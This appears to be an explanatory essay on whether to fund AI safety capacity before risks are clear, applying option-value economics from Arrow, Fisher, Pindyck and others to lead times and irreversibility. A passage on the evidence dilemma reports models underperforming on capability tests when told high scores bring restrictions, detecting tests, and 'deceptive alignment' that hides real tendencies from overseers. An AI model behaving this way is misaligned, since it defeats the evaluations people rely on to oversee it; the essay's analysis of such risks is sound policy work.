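# Investing in AI Safety Capacity Before the Risks Are Clear: Irreversibility, Lead Times and the Value of Waiting

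## What is being decided, and the terms needed to discuss it

Safety measures for advanced artificial intelligence depend on people, methods, organisations and laws that take time to put in place. A government, an AI laboratory or a charitable funder can pay for them now, while nobody knows how large the risks are, or wait for clearer evidence. Early spending may prove unnecessary, but waiting may leave too little time to do the work. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s, mostly for land, factories and pollution.

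The technology in question is general-purpose AI, meaning chatbots and the software agents built on the same models, which can perform many kinds of task. Some of its harms, such as fraud and fake intimate images, already have a long record, so the case for spending on them does not depend on a forecast. The decision is harder for harms with little or no record. A leading example is loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a situation in which AI systems operate beyond anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. That report is the second edition of a survey of the science, which governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

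A regulator with a limited budget can overestimate or underestimate the risk of losing control of AI systems. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), overestimating it draws attention away from harms that are more immediate and easier to measure, while underestimating it lets protection fall behind what the systems can do. Public bodies already have different priorities. The Korea AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States concentrates on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

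### What safety capacity consists of

Safety capacity means the trained people, methods, tools, institutions and legal powers that must exist before anyone can use a safety measure. A ban on releasing dangerous models, for instance, has no effect until someone can tell which models are dangerous. Four kinds of capacity illustrate the range, and they differ considerably in how much of the spending would still be useful if the risk proved small.

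Trained researchers are the hardest kind of capacity to see as an investment, because the money is spent on salaries and stipends, and the funder never gets it back. But the researchers keep their skills. If loss of control comes to look unlikely, someone who has learned to examine the inner workings of a neural network can move to ordinary reliability or security work, so society keeps part of what the funder paid for.

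Evaluation methods are tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda from a meeting of scientists, companies and government institutes, calls for harder tests of offensive cyber ability, studies of how much a model actually helps a would-be attacker, and tests that still work when the model can tell it is being tested. The computers used for testing have other uses, but a test written for one feared ability is worth little if that ability never appears. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* reasonably argues that better measurement helps even then, because it guards against overreaction as well as inaction.

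Incident response covers the staff, plans and lines of communication needed to detect a failure, contain it and recover. Casper and Mindermann gave this work more weight in 2026 than the 2025 agenda had, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Planning for loss of control is recent, since the RAND report on emergency preparedness that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) cites was published only in 2025. Spending on drills and duty rosters can't be recovered through resale, but a team that can also handle ordinary cyberattacks would still have work to do if the AI risks turned out to be small.

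Legal powers include the authority to make developers register a model, open it to inspection or report an accident. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report. Such a law costs the government little, but firms pay to comply with it, and the public loses out if a restriction keeps a useful product off the market. A legislature can repeal the law, but it may still be among the hardest investments to reverse, because companies and agencies will by then have organized their work around it.

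### Irreversibility, sunk costs and two lengths of time

A choice is irreversible if nobody can undo it later, or only at a large cost. A sunk cost is money the buyer cannot recover if the measure it paid for proves unnecessary. Lead time is the time from the decision to build a capacity until it works. Warning lead is the time from a convincing warning until the harm that the capacity is meant to prevent.

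Suppose a householder beside a river is considering a flood barrier made to fit her front door. The maker needs six weeks, and the river authority can forecast a flood three days ahead. The barrier will fit no other door, so its price is sunk once she orders it. If she waits for a forecast, she saves that price as long as no flood comes, but when one does she loses the contents of the ground floor, some of them for good. With a lead time of six weeks and a warning lead of three days, a barrier ordered when the forecast comes would arrive more than five weeks after the flood. Waiting would be sensible if a nearby shop kept barriers of the right size in stock.

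AI is harder to plan for than the river in two respects. First, nobody knows either length of time precisely, though some rough estimates exist. Second, the householder trusts the forecast, whereas people who follow AI closely disagree about what would count as a convincing warning. The warning lead starts only when funders are convinced, so a funder that demands stronger proof will respond to fewer false alarms but have less time left when it does respond.

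Besides the sunk cost of preparing, delay can have irreversible effects. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall them. A government that puts off building the means to test models may therefore miss the chance to test one before release, and later spending cannot restore that chance.

### The evidence dilemma

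In the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025), who chaired a group of 96 experts, gave this predicament its usual name, the "evidence dilemma". AI sometimes advances quickly and unexpectedly, so policymakers often have to weigh a risk before much scientific evidence about it exists. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared, and after a sudden leap in capabilities it may be too late to reduce the risk.

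The 2026 edition keeps this structure but makes early action sound more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too soon can entrench ineffective interventions, or even do harm. The new wording has some economic significance, because an unnecessary measure wastes only its sunk cost, while an entrenched one keeps incurring costs and is therefore closer to an irreversible choice.

Bengio and colleagues trace the slow arrival of evidence, and the dilemma it creates, to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers keeping much of what they know to themselves; competition between companies and slow institutions make the dilemma worse. One of the scientific gaps directly affects warnings. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on a test of their abilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. Models also now distinguish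 tests from real use more often than before. These are laboratory results, and the behaviour may not carry over to ordinary deployment. If it does, a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until the model is already in use, leaving a warning lead close to zero.

According to the 2025 edition, early-warning schemes may ease the dilemma. Some trigger particular safety measures when new evidence of a risk appears, and others require a developer to show evidence of safety before releasing a model. But a trigger is useful only if the measures are ready when the evidence appears, so somebody still has to decide how much to build beforehand.

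Bengio and the other experts present both sides of the case for preparing early for loss of control. If the risk is substantial, dealing with it will take a great deal of advance work, both on technical problems and on the capacity for evaluation and governance. Waiting until the risk is clear might not leave time for that work, at least if progress is extremely rapid and "deceptive alignment" is common. Deceptively aligned systems at first appear to serve their overseers' intentions, and their real tendencies are hard to detect. The experts also ask policymakers to consider the costs of each form of preparation and the possibility that the risk never materialises.

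A government could wait longer if progress is slow or if misbehaviour shows itself early. The experts did not agree on which situation they faced. Some thought loss of control within several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe.

Later work has not settled the matter. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, and that the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk remained uncertain. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann were describing behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October 2026, rates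 such scenarios as only weakly plausible. That rating makes it hard to say that the warning has started to arrive, as Casper and Mindermann's account implies.

### Whether a high standard of evidence delays the evidence

The dilemma as usually stated assumes that waiting will produce evidence, which *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) disputes. The paper criticizes arguments for holding AI regulation to a high standard of proof. Governor Gavin Newsom, for example, appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of advanced models. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in 2024 that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt highly committal policy.

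The case against them starts with the existing evidence, which Casper and colleagues regard as a skewed sample. Companies hold much of it and publish what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never issued a public report on why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. Researchers, meanwhile, favor effects that are easy to measure. A clean record is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986.

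Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down a product's dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. Where no law requires documentation, some evidence of those dangers is therefore never created. A legislature that insists on proof before it passes any rule may be waiting for evidence that only a rule would produce.

Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on packaging is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly. They list 15 process measures, including national AI institutes, registration of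 the largest models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. In February 2025 they compared Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Five of the seven had an institute, only the European Union had enacted a duty to report incidents, and none fully required independent risk assessments.

Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that the measures would burden developers by arguing that paperwork is less burdensome than a ban, and that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts. They also address the fear that reporting duties would lead to heavier regulation, arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers.

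The mechanism is convincing, but the claim about its cost is not, because Casper and colleagues call the cost of registering some companies by mistake practically negligible without estimating it. Their historical parallels (tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer, climate change) are all risks that proved real, so they illustrate the harm delay can do but not how often alarms are false. The argument also supports information-gathering much better than it supports other safety capacity, since a register of models is cheap and a standing response team or a generation of trained researchers is not. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the sceptics whom Casper and colleagues quote, object that there are no past data for calibrating an estimate of catastrophic risk from AI. A reporting duty doesn't need such an estimate, but it is much harder to see how anyone could decide the size of a large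 sunk investment without at least a rough one.

Some of the documents in this debate share writers. Bommasani and Casper were in the writing groups for both editions of the International AI Safety Report, and Casper was also a lead writer of the Singapore agenda, so agreement between these documents should not count as independent confirmation.

### Where the economic approach comes from

The economics of such choices began with land use. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a planner should decide whether to develop a natural area when the value of preserving it will become clearer later. They found that a planner who ignores the prospect of learning will develop too readily, because development removes a choice that waiting would have kept open. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment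 Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), where a firm's chance to build a factory resembles a financial option, because the firm can choose when to use it but can use it only once. Economists call the gain from keeping the decision open the option value of waiting. Whether this idea favours waiting to invest in AI safety depends partly on lead times, which the simplest model leaves out. Much of the spending is sunk and more evidence is on the way, which favours waiting, but the chance to build safety capacity in time may not last through the delay as the natural area does.

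## The two-period model: why waiting for information has value

A planner who must decide today can only choose what looks best on average. If she can wait, she may learn which of her guesses was right and choose accordingly. Economists measure the value of waiting with a two-period model, originally about a piece of land.

### Preserve now, choose again later

Arrow and Fisher concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that an efficient policy will generally restrict an activity whose environmental costs are uncertain and irreversible. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris whose route threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain benefit with its expected value (the average of possible outcomes, weighted by probability) take irreversible decisions too often, even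 if they are indifferent to risk.

The derivation is easiest to follow in the notation of Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). The planner chooses d₁ in the first period and d₂ in the second, and each can be 0 (leave the land alone) or 1 (develop it). Nobody can undo development, so choosing d₁ = 1 settles the use of the land in both periods. The first-period benefit, net of environmental costs, is B₁(d₁). The second-period benefit, in present value, is B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), where θ is whatever the planner does not yet know, such as the value of unstudied plants. She learns θ at the start of the second period, whether or not she developed the land in the first.

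If she preserves the land now and chooses again once she knows θ, she can expect

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

E means the expected value over all the possible values of θ. The maximum sits inside it because she will pick the better use of the land in each case. If she develops at once, she can expect

V̂(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)],

and she should do so only if this is the larger of the two.

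Now take a planner who ignores the fact that she will learn anything. She works out today which use of the land will be better on average in the second period, and commits herself to it. For her, preserving the land in the first period is worth

V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have calculated in this way. Immediate development is worth the same to both planners, since news about land that is already under concrete cannot change what anyone does with it. The two therefore differ only in how they value preservation:

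V̂(0) − V∗(0) = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

This is Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value, the value of future information given that nobody has yet taken the irreversible step. It equals the expected payoff from making the best choice after the information arrives, minus the highest expected payoff from choosing before it arrives, or E[max] − max[E].

The value of learning θ cannot be negative. A planner who learns θ could ignore it and follow the plan that looked best on average, which would give her exactly max[E]. If she instead chooses the best use of the land for each θ, she does at least as well in every case, and therefore on average. (This is Jensen's inequality, which applies because the maximum is a convex function.) The value is zero when the same use of the land is best for every θ.

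*Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that could be cleared for farmland. Preserving the forest for both periods is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not, while preserving it now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a planner who commits today to one of these plans will preserve the forest for both periods, with an expected value of 190. A planner who preserves it now and waits to learn its value will later clear it only if it turns out to be poor, which raises the expected value to 230, the average of 320 and 140. The option value is the difference of 40, which comes entirely from being able to clear a poor forest instead of preserving it.

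The option value in arguments about waiting for evidence does not depend on risk aversion. Environmental economists also use the term for an older concept, due to Cicchetti and Freeman (1971), that does depend on risk aversion and can be negative.

### A profitable factory that should wait

Dixit and Pindyck's version replaces the land with a firm's investment. The basic example appears in Pindyck (1990), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. A firm can instantly build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The firm discounts the future at 10 percent a year, and it cannot get its $800 back.

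Business schools teach that a firm should invest whenever the net present value is positive, meaning that the discounted revenue exceeds the cost. The expected price is $100 in every year, so the revenue is worth $1,100 today. The net present value is therefore $300, and by this rule the firm should build.

But suppose it waits a year and builds only if the price rises. Half the time it then pays $800 for a factory worth $1,650, and half the time it does nothing. Discounted to today, that plan is worth $386, so the flexibility to decide next year is worth $86.

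The $86 is the sum of three effects. By waiting, the firm gives up the first year's revenue of $100 but gains about $73 by paying the $800 a year later. Only the third effect, a gain of about $114, comes from information, because half the time the firm learns that the factory would lose money and doesn't build it.

Pindyck concludes that the firm should count the lost option among the costs of building. An investment's value must exceed its price by at least the value of the flexibility it uses up. Waiting would still be better even if the firm could remove all the price risk by selling its widgets in advance on a futures market, so this premium is not compensation for bearing risk.

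Two changes to the example would reverse the advice. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build today, because the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the chance of avoiding a mistake. The firm should also build today if it could not build later, because $300 is better than nothing. Pindyck's examples of when a firm may be unable to wait are a patent that is about to expire and a rival about to enter a market with room for only one firm. He writes that the less time a firm has to delay, and the more the delay costs, the less irreversibility should affect its decision.

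### Are the two option values the same?

Fisher thought they were. He rewrote the factory problem in the notation of the land problem, then subtracted the value of an investment the firm can make only today from the value of one it can also make later. Most of the terms appeared to cancel, leaving E[max] minus max[E] again. The result would have been useful because it would have let environmental economists borrow from the much larger literature on financial options. It also matched the intuition, which still holds, that postponing a decision has value only if the decision maker learns in the meantime, and that learning has value only if the decision is still open.

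Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, rejected the proof. They split Dixit and Pindyck's value into the value of new information, which is Arrow and Fisher's quantity, and the value of postponement itself, which has nothing to do with uncertainty. In Pindyck's factory example, the information is worth $114 and postponement without news would cost the firm $27, so Dixit and Pindyck's value is $86 after rounding. (Michael Hanemann, also named in the title, had generalized the environmental version in 1989.)

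Fisher's terms cancel only if someone who expected to learn nothing would also wait. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, suggest that he tacitly assumed this and show that the two values then coincide, provided both use the same fallback for the case where nobody invests. The assumption fits a planner who would leave the land alone anyway, but not Pindyck's firm, which would build today if it expected to learn nothing.

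The gap between the two measures matters in practice. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) uses the factory example from Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book, where all the sums of money are twice as large, and finds an option value of 173 on one measure and 227 on the other. The paper reports that Fisher conceded the point in 2005. It also finds that the measures agree mainly when the decision is easy and diverge when someone might want advice.

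The dispute matters here because a positive value of information is not by itself a reason to wait. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives the example of a project that costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with even odds. Doing it now is worth 1. Waiting to learn the payoff is worth 1.5 before discounting. If delay reduces all values by 40 percent, waiting is worth only 0.9, and the decision maker should go ahead now, although the information would have been worth 0.3 to her had she waited. For a simple rule on when to postpone, Traeger prefers Dixit and Pindyck's measure, which falls to zero whenever acting now is best. Arrow and Fisher's measure, together with a separate figure for the option of acting later without news, shows more clearly what the decision maker is giving up.

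The size of these values in practice is much less certain than the algebra. The OECD found only a handful of studies. One, on tropical forests in Costa Rica, found that quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Another surveyed 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, and found that the cost of committing now rather than learning for another year was more than 75 percent of what people would pay for the improvement. That survey was small and its questions were hypothetical, and neither study is much evidence of what a government would learn by waiting a year in some other field.

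### The same calculation for safety capacity

The numbers in this example are made up. Safety capacity, such as a team with the tools to contain a dangerous AI system, costs 10. The risk it addresses is real with probability 0.2. If the risk is real, capacity that is ready in time prevents a loss of 100. If the risk is not real, the 10 is wasted. Spending is therefore the irreversible step, like development in the land model.

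Suppose also that a perfect signal will show whether the risk is real before any harm occurs, and that the funder can build the capacity the moment she sees it. There is no discounting, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Plan | Risk is real (probability 0.2) | Risk is not real (probability 0.8) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build now | 100 − 10 = 90 | −10 | 10 |
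| Wait for the signal, then build if needed | 90 | 0 | 18 |

Building now has a positive net present value (10), as the factory did ($300), but waiting has a higher one (18). In Fisher's terms, E[max] is 18 and max[E] is 10, so the option value is 8. This is the expected saving from not building when the risk is not real, 0.8 × 10. The two definitions of option value agree in this example because delay carries no penalty.

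The option value does not depend on the size of the loss, which is 100 here. Waiting averts the disaster as surely as building now, so the case for delay is the same whether the loss is 100 or 10,000. The advice to wait is correct if the signal is perfect and the funder can build instantly, and anyone who finds it absurd probably doubts one of those assumptions.

### The option that regulators hold

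The best-known use of this reasoning against early AI legislation is *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. A regulator can act now or keep its authority in reserve until it knows more. Rinehart calls this choice a regulatory real option, by analogy with a firm's right to invest later. He thinks commentators misread the "pacing problem", their frequent complaint that technology changes faster than the law. In a young market, he argues, the best response to a widening gap between the two is often to wait and see where problems arise.

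He adds that existing law applies to AI while regulators wait. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection, product recalls and the courts. He concedes that the regulator's option to wait creates uncertainty for companies, which often lobby for clear rules to end it, but he thinks a badly designed state law could leave everyone worse off. To critics who say the risks are too great for delay, he replies that robust tools already exist, that speculative risks should be handled at the federal level, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

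Pindyck's reasoning applies to restrictive laws because they are costly and hard to reverse. The expected benefits of such a law should therefore have to exceed its expected costs by some margin. That margin can be smaller for a law that lapses after two years unless the legislature renews it, since the legislature gives up less by passing it.

But as the OECD points out, there is nothing to gain by waiting if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Even real information can be worthless if it would not change the decision. In the made-up example, building is worthwhile whenever the probability of the risk exceeds 10 percent. Suppose the signal appears in only half of the cases where the risk is real, and never when it isn't. A funder who sees no signal should lower her estimate from 20 percent to about 11 percent, which is still high enough to build. She would build with or without the signal,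 so waiting would be worth 10, the same as building now. If the signal instead caught 80 percent of real risks, its absence would bring her estimate below 5 percent. She would then do better to keep her money, and waiting would be worth 14.4.

So the quality of detection largely determines how much Rinehart's option is worth, and he is right to stress it. But the tests and the people who run them are themselves safety capacity, and someone has to pay for them before the evidence arrives. His argument for holding back restrictions therefore supports spending early on measurement.

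The option to wait also requires the ability to act in time once the information arrives. Pindyck's example assumes this ability, because the firm can build its factory instantly. Real firms, he notes, get their investment opportunities from managerial resources, technological knowledge and reputation, much of which they have built up over years. A regulator with legal authority but no staff who understand the technology is in a weaker position than Rinehart's analogy implies, because it may be unable to exercise the option it nominally holds. Recall powers and lawsuits work mostly after a product has caused problems. That is good enough for many consumer harms, but damage can be irreversible, just as spending can.

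*Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI systems powerful enough to transform society, accepts Rinehart's caution about early rules but concludes that governments should build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear, while avoiding overregulation in the short term. It explicitly assumes that such capacity has long lead times. Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, also looks for measures that keep options open, arguing that only ideologues claim to be certain how a poorly understood technology will develop.

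In options terms, these writers treat spending on capacity as the price of holding an option, and passing a restrictive rule as exercising it. The distinction is useful, but it does not show that the option is worth its price. Money spent on capacity is largely unrecoverable, so a funder can ask whether to build now or wait, as Rinehart asks about rules. In the example above, waiting was worth 18 and building now was worth 10. But that example assumed capacity could be built instantly. If capacity begun after the signal always came too late, waiting would be worth nothing, and building now would still be worth 10.

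## When irreversibility favours acting early instead

A funder who waits keeps her money, but harm done in the meantime may be permanent. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility, one that favours waiting and one that favours acting early. If a government makes coal-burning power stations install scrubbers, the cost is sunk, and the government gives up the chance to learn first whether they are needed. But acid rain can permanently damage a lake, and Pindyck calls the damage avoided by acting early a "sunk benefit".

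Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects, so it overvalues policies with large sunk costs and undervalues policies that prevent permanent damage. In AI safety, a sunk benefit might come from catching a dangerous model before its developer publishes the weights.

### A pollution policy, now or in ten years

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, illustrates the conflict with a numerical example. A country emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2 percent of the stock decays annually. Ending the emissions would cost $2 billion, all of it sunk, and the discount rate is 4 percent. The country can pay now or decide in ten years. By then the annual damage per ton will have changed to $10 or $30, with equal probability, and it will stay there.

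A ton emitted today does about $333 of damage over its lifetime ($20 divided by 0.06, the sum of the discount and decay rates). A year's emissions therefore do $100 million of damage, and emissions that continue forever do $2.5 billion. The policy has a net present value of $0.5 billion, so a conventional analyst would adopt it today.

If the country waits, it will adopt the policy in year ten only if the damage has risen to $30, because the policy breaks even at $16. Let K be the cost of the policy, r the discount rate and T the ten years of delay. Compared with waiting, acting now costs the country

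F_C = K(1 − ½e^(−rT)),

because waiting postpones the $2 billion and gives an even chance of never paying it. Let D₀ be the present value of the damage from permanent emissions at $20 a ton ($2.5 billion), and D_L the same thing at $10 a ton ($1.25 billion). Acting now gains the country

F_B = D₀(1 − e^(−rT)) + ½D_L e^(−rT).

The first term is the damage from ten more years of emissions. The second is the damage after year ten if the harm turns out to be low and the country never adopts the policy. F_C is $1.330 billion and F_B is $1.243 billion, so the country should wait, although the policy passes the conventional test. The margin is small, and Pindyck shows that several changes would reverse or widen it.

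| Case (amounts in billions of dollars) | Cost of acting now | Benefit of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait, by 0.087 |
| Pollutant decays at 1 percent a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act, by 0.162 |
| Damage per ton moves to $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait, by 0.506 |
| Country can recover 90 percent of the cost in year ten | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act, by 0.098 |

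Slower decay makes the damage more nearly irreversible and acting now the better choice, but in these formulas that is only because it increases the total damage. Halving the decay rate also doubles the policy's ordinary net present value, to $1 billion. A pollutant that decayed faster but did proportionately more harm each year would give the same answer. The sunk benefit here is the damage that delay allows, so a planner who has already counted that damage should not add a premium because it is permanent.

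Widening the range of outcomes to $0 and $40 leaves the average at $20 but makes waiting far more attractive. A country that had acted early would regret it more if the damage fell to zero. The higher damage in the bad outcome makes no difference, because a country that had waited would adopt the policy in that case anyway. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". It implies that a terrible worst case supports early action only if it raises the average. This holds only if the country can end its emissions in year ten as easily as today and the worst damage doesn't start before then.

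Acting early is better if the country can recover more than about 75 percent of its money by cancelling the policy. Spending on trained researchers who can move to other useful work is closer to this case than spending on a specialized test, but it is unclear whether it would keep three-quarters of its value.

Pindyck also lets the country choose how much to cut, with each further ton costing more to eliminate. In one version, the country would cut emissions to about 192,000 tons if it acted now. It does $68 million better by waiting, then cutting to 87,500 tons after bad news and hardly at all after good news. If the cost of eliminating the first ton falls from $4,000 to $1,000, acting now is better by $76 million. The country can make only one cut in this model, so Pindyck does not test a small cut now followed by a larger one later.

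His continuous-time models let the country adopt the policy at any moment, while the damage per ton drifts unpredictably and never becomes certain. The country should act once that damage reaches a threshold. In the 1998 model, the threshold is the ordinary break-even level multiplied by a factor that grows with uncertainty. If the discount rate is 4 percent and the damage has no trend and a volatility of 20 percent a year, the factor is two. In the 2001 model, the stock of pollution is also uncertain and never decays. At the same settings, the benefits must still be more than twice the cost to justify acting. An upward trend in the damage lowers the threshold. A larger stock also lowers it, because damage in this model rises with the square of the stock.

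### When failing to act closes the option

In Pindyck's models, then, waiting still has value even when the damage is permanent, because the country can always stop its remaining emissions later. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider what happens when stopping later would not help. Their main example is a lake in which polluted water feeds algae and drives out trout. If the authorities reduce the pollution soon enough, the trout may recover over many years. If they wait too long, another species may have replaced the trout, and cleaner water will not bring them back.

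Fisher and Hanemann call a period "critical" if a planner who doesn't control pollution during that period expects that controlling it later will never be worthwhile, whatever she learns. News that arrives later has no economic value to a planner who did nothing, because it cannot change her decision. It may still be valuable to a planner who acted, because she can relax the controls. The prospect of learning therefore strengthens the case for acting during a critical period, which is the opposite of its effect in the factory problem.

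The relevant irreversibility is economic. Even if the trout died out, the period would not be critical if other benefits of clean water still justified controls later. Conversely, a planner might be physically able to reverse a decision but never find it worth the cost.

The result is weaker one period earlier. Suppose a planner who does nothing today will have one more useful chance to act. Information that arrives before that last chance is valuable to her even if she does nothing today, and Fisher and Hanemann show that the net effect of learning can then favour either acting now or waiting. They suspect that acting usually preserves more of the value of information, but they treat this as an empirical question. For AI safety, the argument for starting to build a capacity now is strongest if this is the last period in which starting would be useful, which depends on the lead time. It's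 not enough to show that the opportunity to build it will eventually end.

### Does expecting to learn justify more prevention now?

According to the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, governments facing a threat of serious and irreversible damage should not delay affordable precautions just because the science is unsettled. Economists have asked the narrower question of whether a society that expects the science to improve should do more prevention today than one that expects to learn nothing.

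*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a general test for how the prospect of better research should change the amount of a hazardous activity today. Let x be that amount and p the current probabilities of the possible harms. Let J(x, p) be the best payoff society can expect later, and J_x the change in that payoff from slightly more activity today. Better research spreads people's later beliefs more widely around the same average. If J_x is concave in p (its graph curves downward), this spreading lowers the average value of J_x, so society should do less of the activity now. If J_x is convex, society should do more. If it is neither, the test gives no general answer.

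Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, point out that the test is often inconclusive for pollutants that accumulate. Charles Kolstad's work on greenhouse gases illustrates the difficulty. In his 1992 model, which Pindyck summarizes, the gas stays in the atmosphere permanently and society learns more about the net benefits of reducing it between periods. If emission controls have no sunk cost, faster learning means lower initial emissions. If the cost is at least partly sunk, faster learning can raise or lower them. In Kolstad's 1996 model, society cannot relax its controls once they are in place, and the prospect of learning no longer favours early precaution.

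Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that the irreversibility effect fails even in what they considered a textbook model of global warming. Sometimes the prospect of learning justifies higher emissions today. According to Gollier and colleagues, the problem is that past emissions limit future choices and also add directly to later damage, an effect that Arrow and Fisher's argument does not cover.

Gollier and colleagues use a simple model to identify what decides whether better research should raise or lower consumption today. People consume a substance that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage in the second period is proportional to the amount that has accumulated. Between the periods, researchers learn more about how toxic it is. Better research makes society better off on average, because people can adjust their later consumption to the news, and this reduces the need to hold back now. But people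 will also expose themselves to more of the substance after good news than after bad, which makes their future more variable from today's standpoint, and a cautious society holds back now to protect itself against that variability.

The balance depends on the utility function v, which measures how much people value consumption. Economists measure risk aversion by A = −v″/v′ and "prudence", the strength of the motive to save against future risks, by P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues find that better research justifies more prevention now only if P is at least 2A. This condition is sufficient if the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes, or if the utility function belongs to the standard HARA family. For other utility functions, there is always some risk for which the answer reverses.

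Under the common assumption of constant relative risk aversion, the condition requires a coefficient of risk aversion below 1. At exactly 1, learning makes no difference unless some irreversibility constrains later choices. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates from 0.1 to 100. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, put the usual range in macroeconomics and finance at 2 to 5, or higher. At 2 or above, expecting to learn is a reason for somewhat less prevention today.

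In a numerical example where this coefficient is 0.5, going from no information to the best research considered reduces early consumption from 10 to 4. It falls below 2 if society cannot remove the substance faster than it decays, because people then consume less early on to avoid being stuck with too much of it. With a coefficient of 2, this irreversibility and the effect of learning have opposite effects on early consumption, and better research sometimes lowers it and sometimes raises it.

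Economists disagree mainly about emphasis. Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, conclude that irreversibility supports precaution but that other effects leave the economic basis for it weak. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable to early action. It finds that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognize, including whenever information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. But it also finds that the effect fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Under constant relative risk aversion, that unwillingness corresponds to a high coefficient of risk aversion, so the two lines of work agree about when irreversibility stops supporting early action.

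These results compare a society that expects to learn with one that does not, and they don't determine whether prevention is worthwhile. A society with a coefficient of 2 might still want a great deal of prevention now, but it cannot justify that prevention merely by saying that the science is unsettled and will improve.

### Information that somebody has to produce

In the cases so far, information arrives whatever society does. In *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* (1984), A. Myrick Freeman considered a planner who can learn about a piece of land only by developing some of it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, call this "dependent learning", and call learning that doesn't require development "independent learning". They accept Freeman's conclusion that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

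They disagree about how often it occurs. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But for many decisions about land, the main uncertainty is about what development would destroy. A biologist can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Someone has to fund and organize the research, but the learning is still independent because it does not require the irreversible step.

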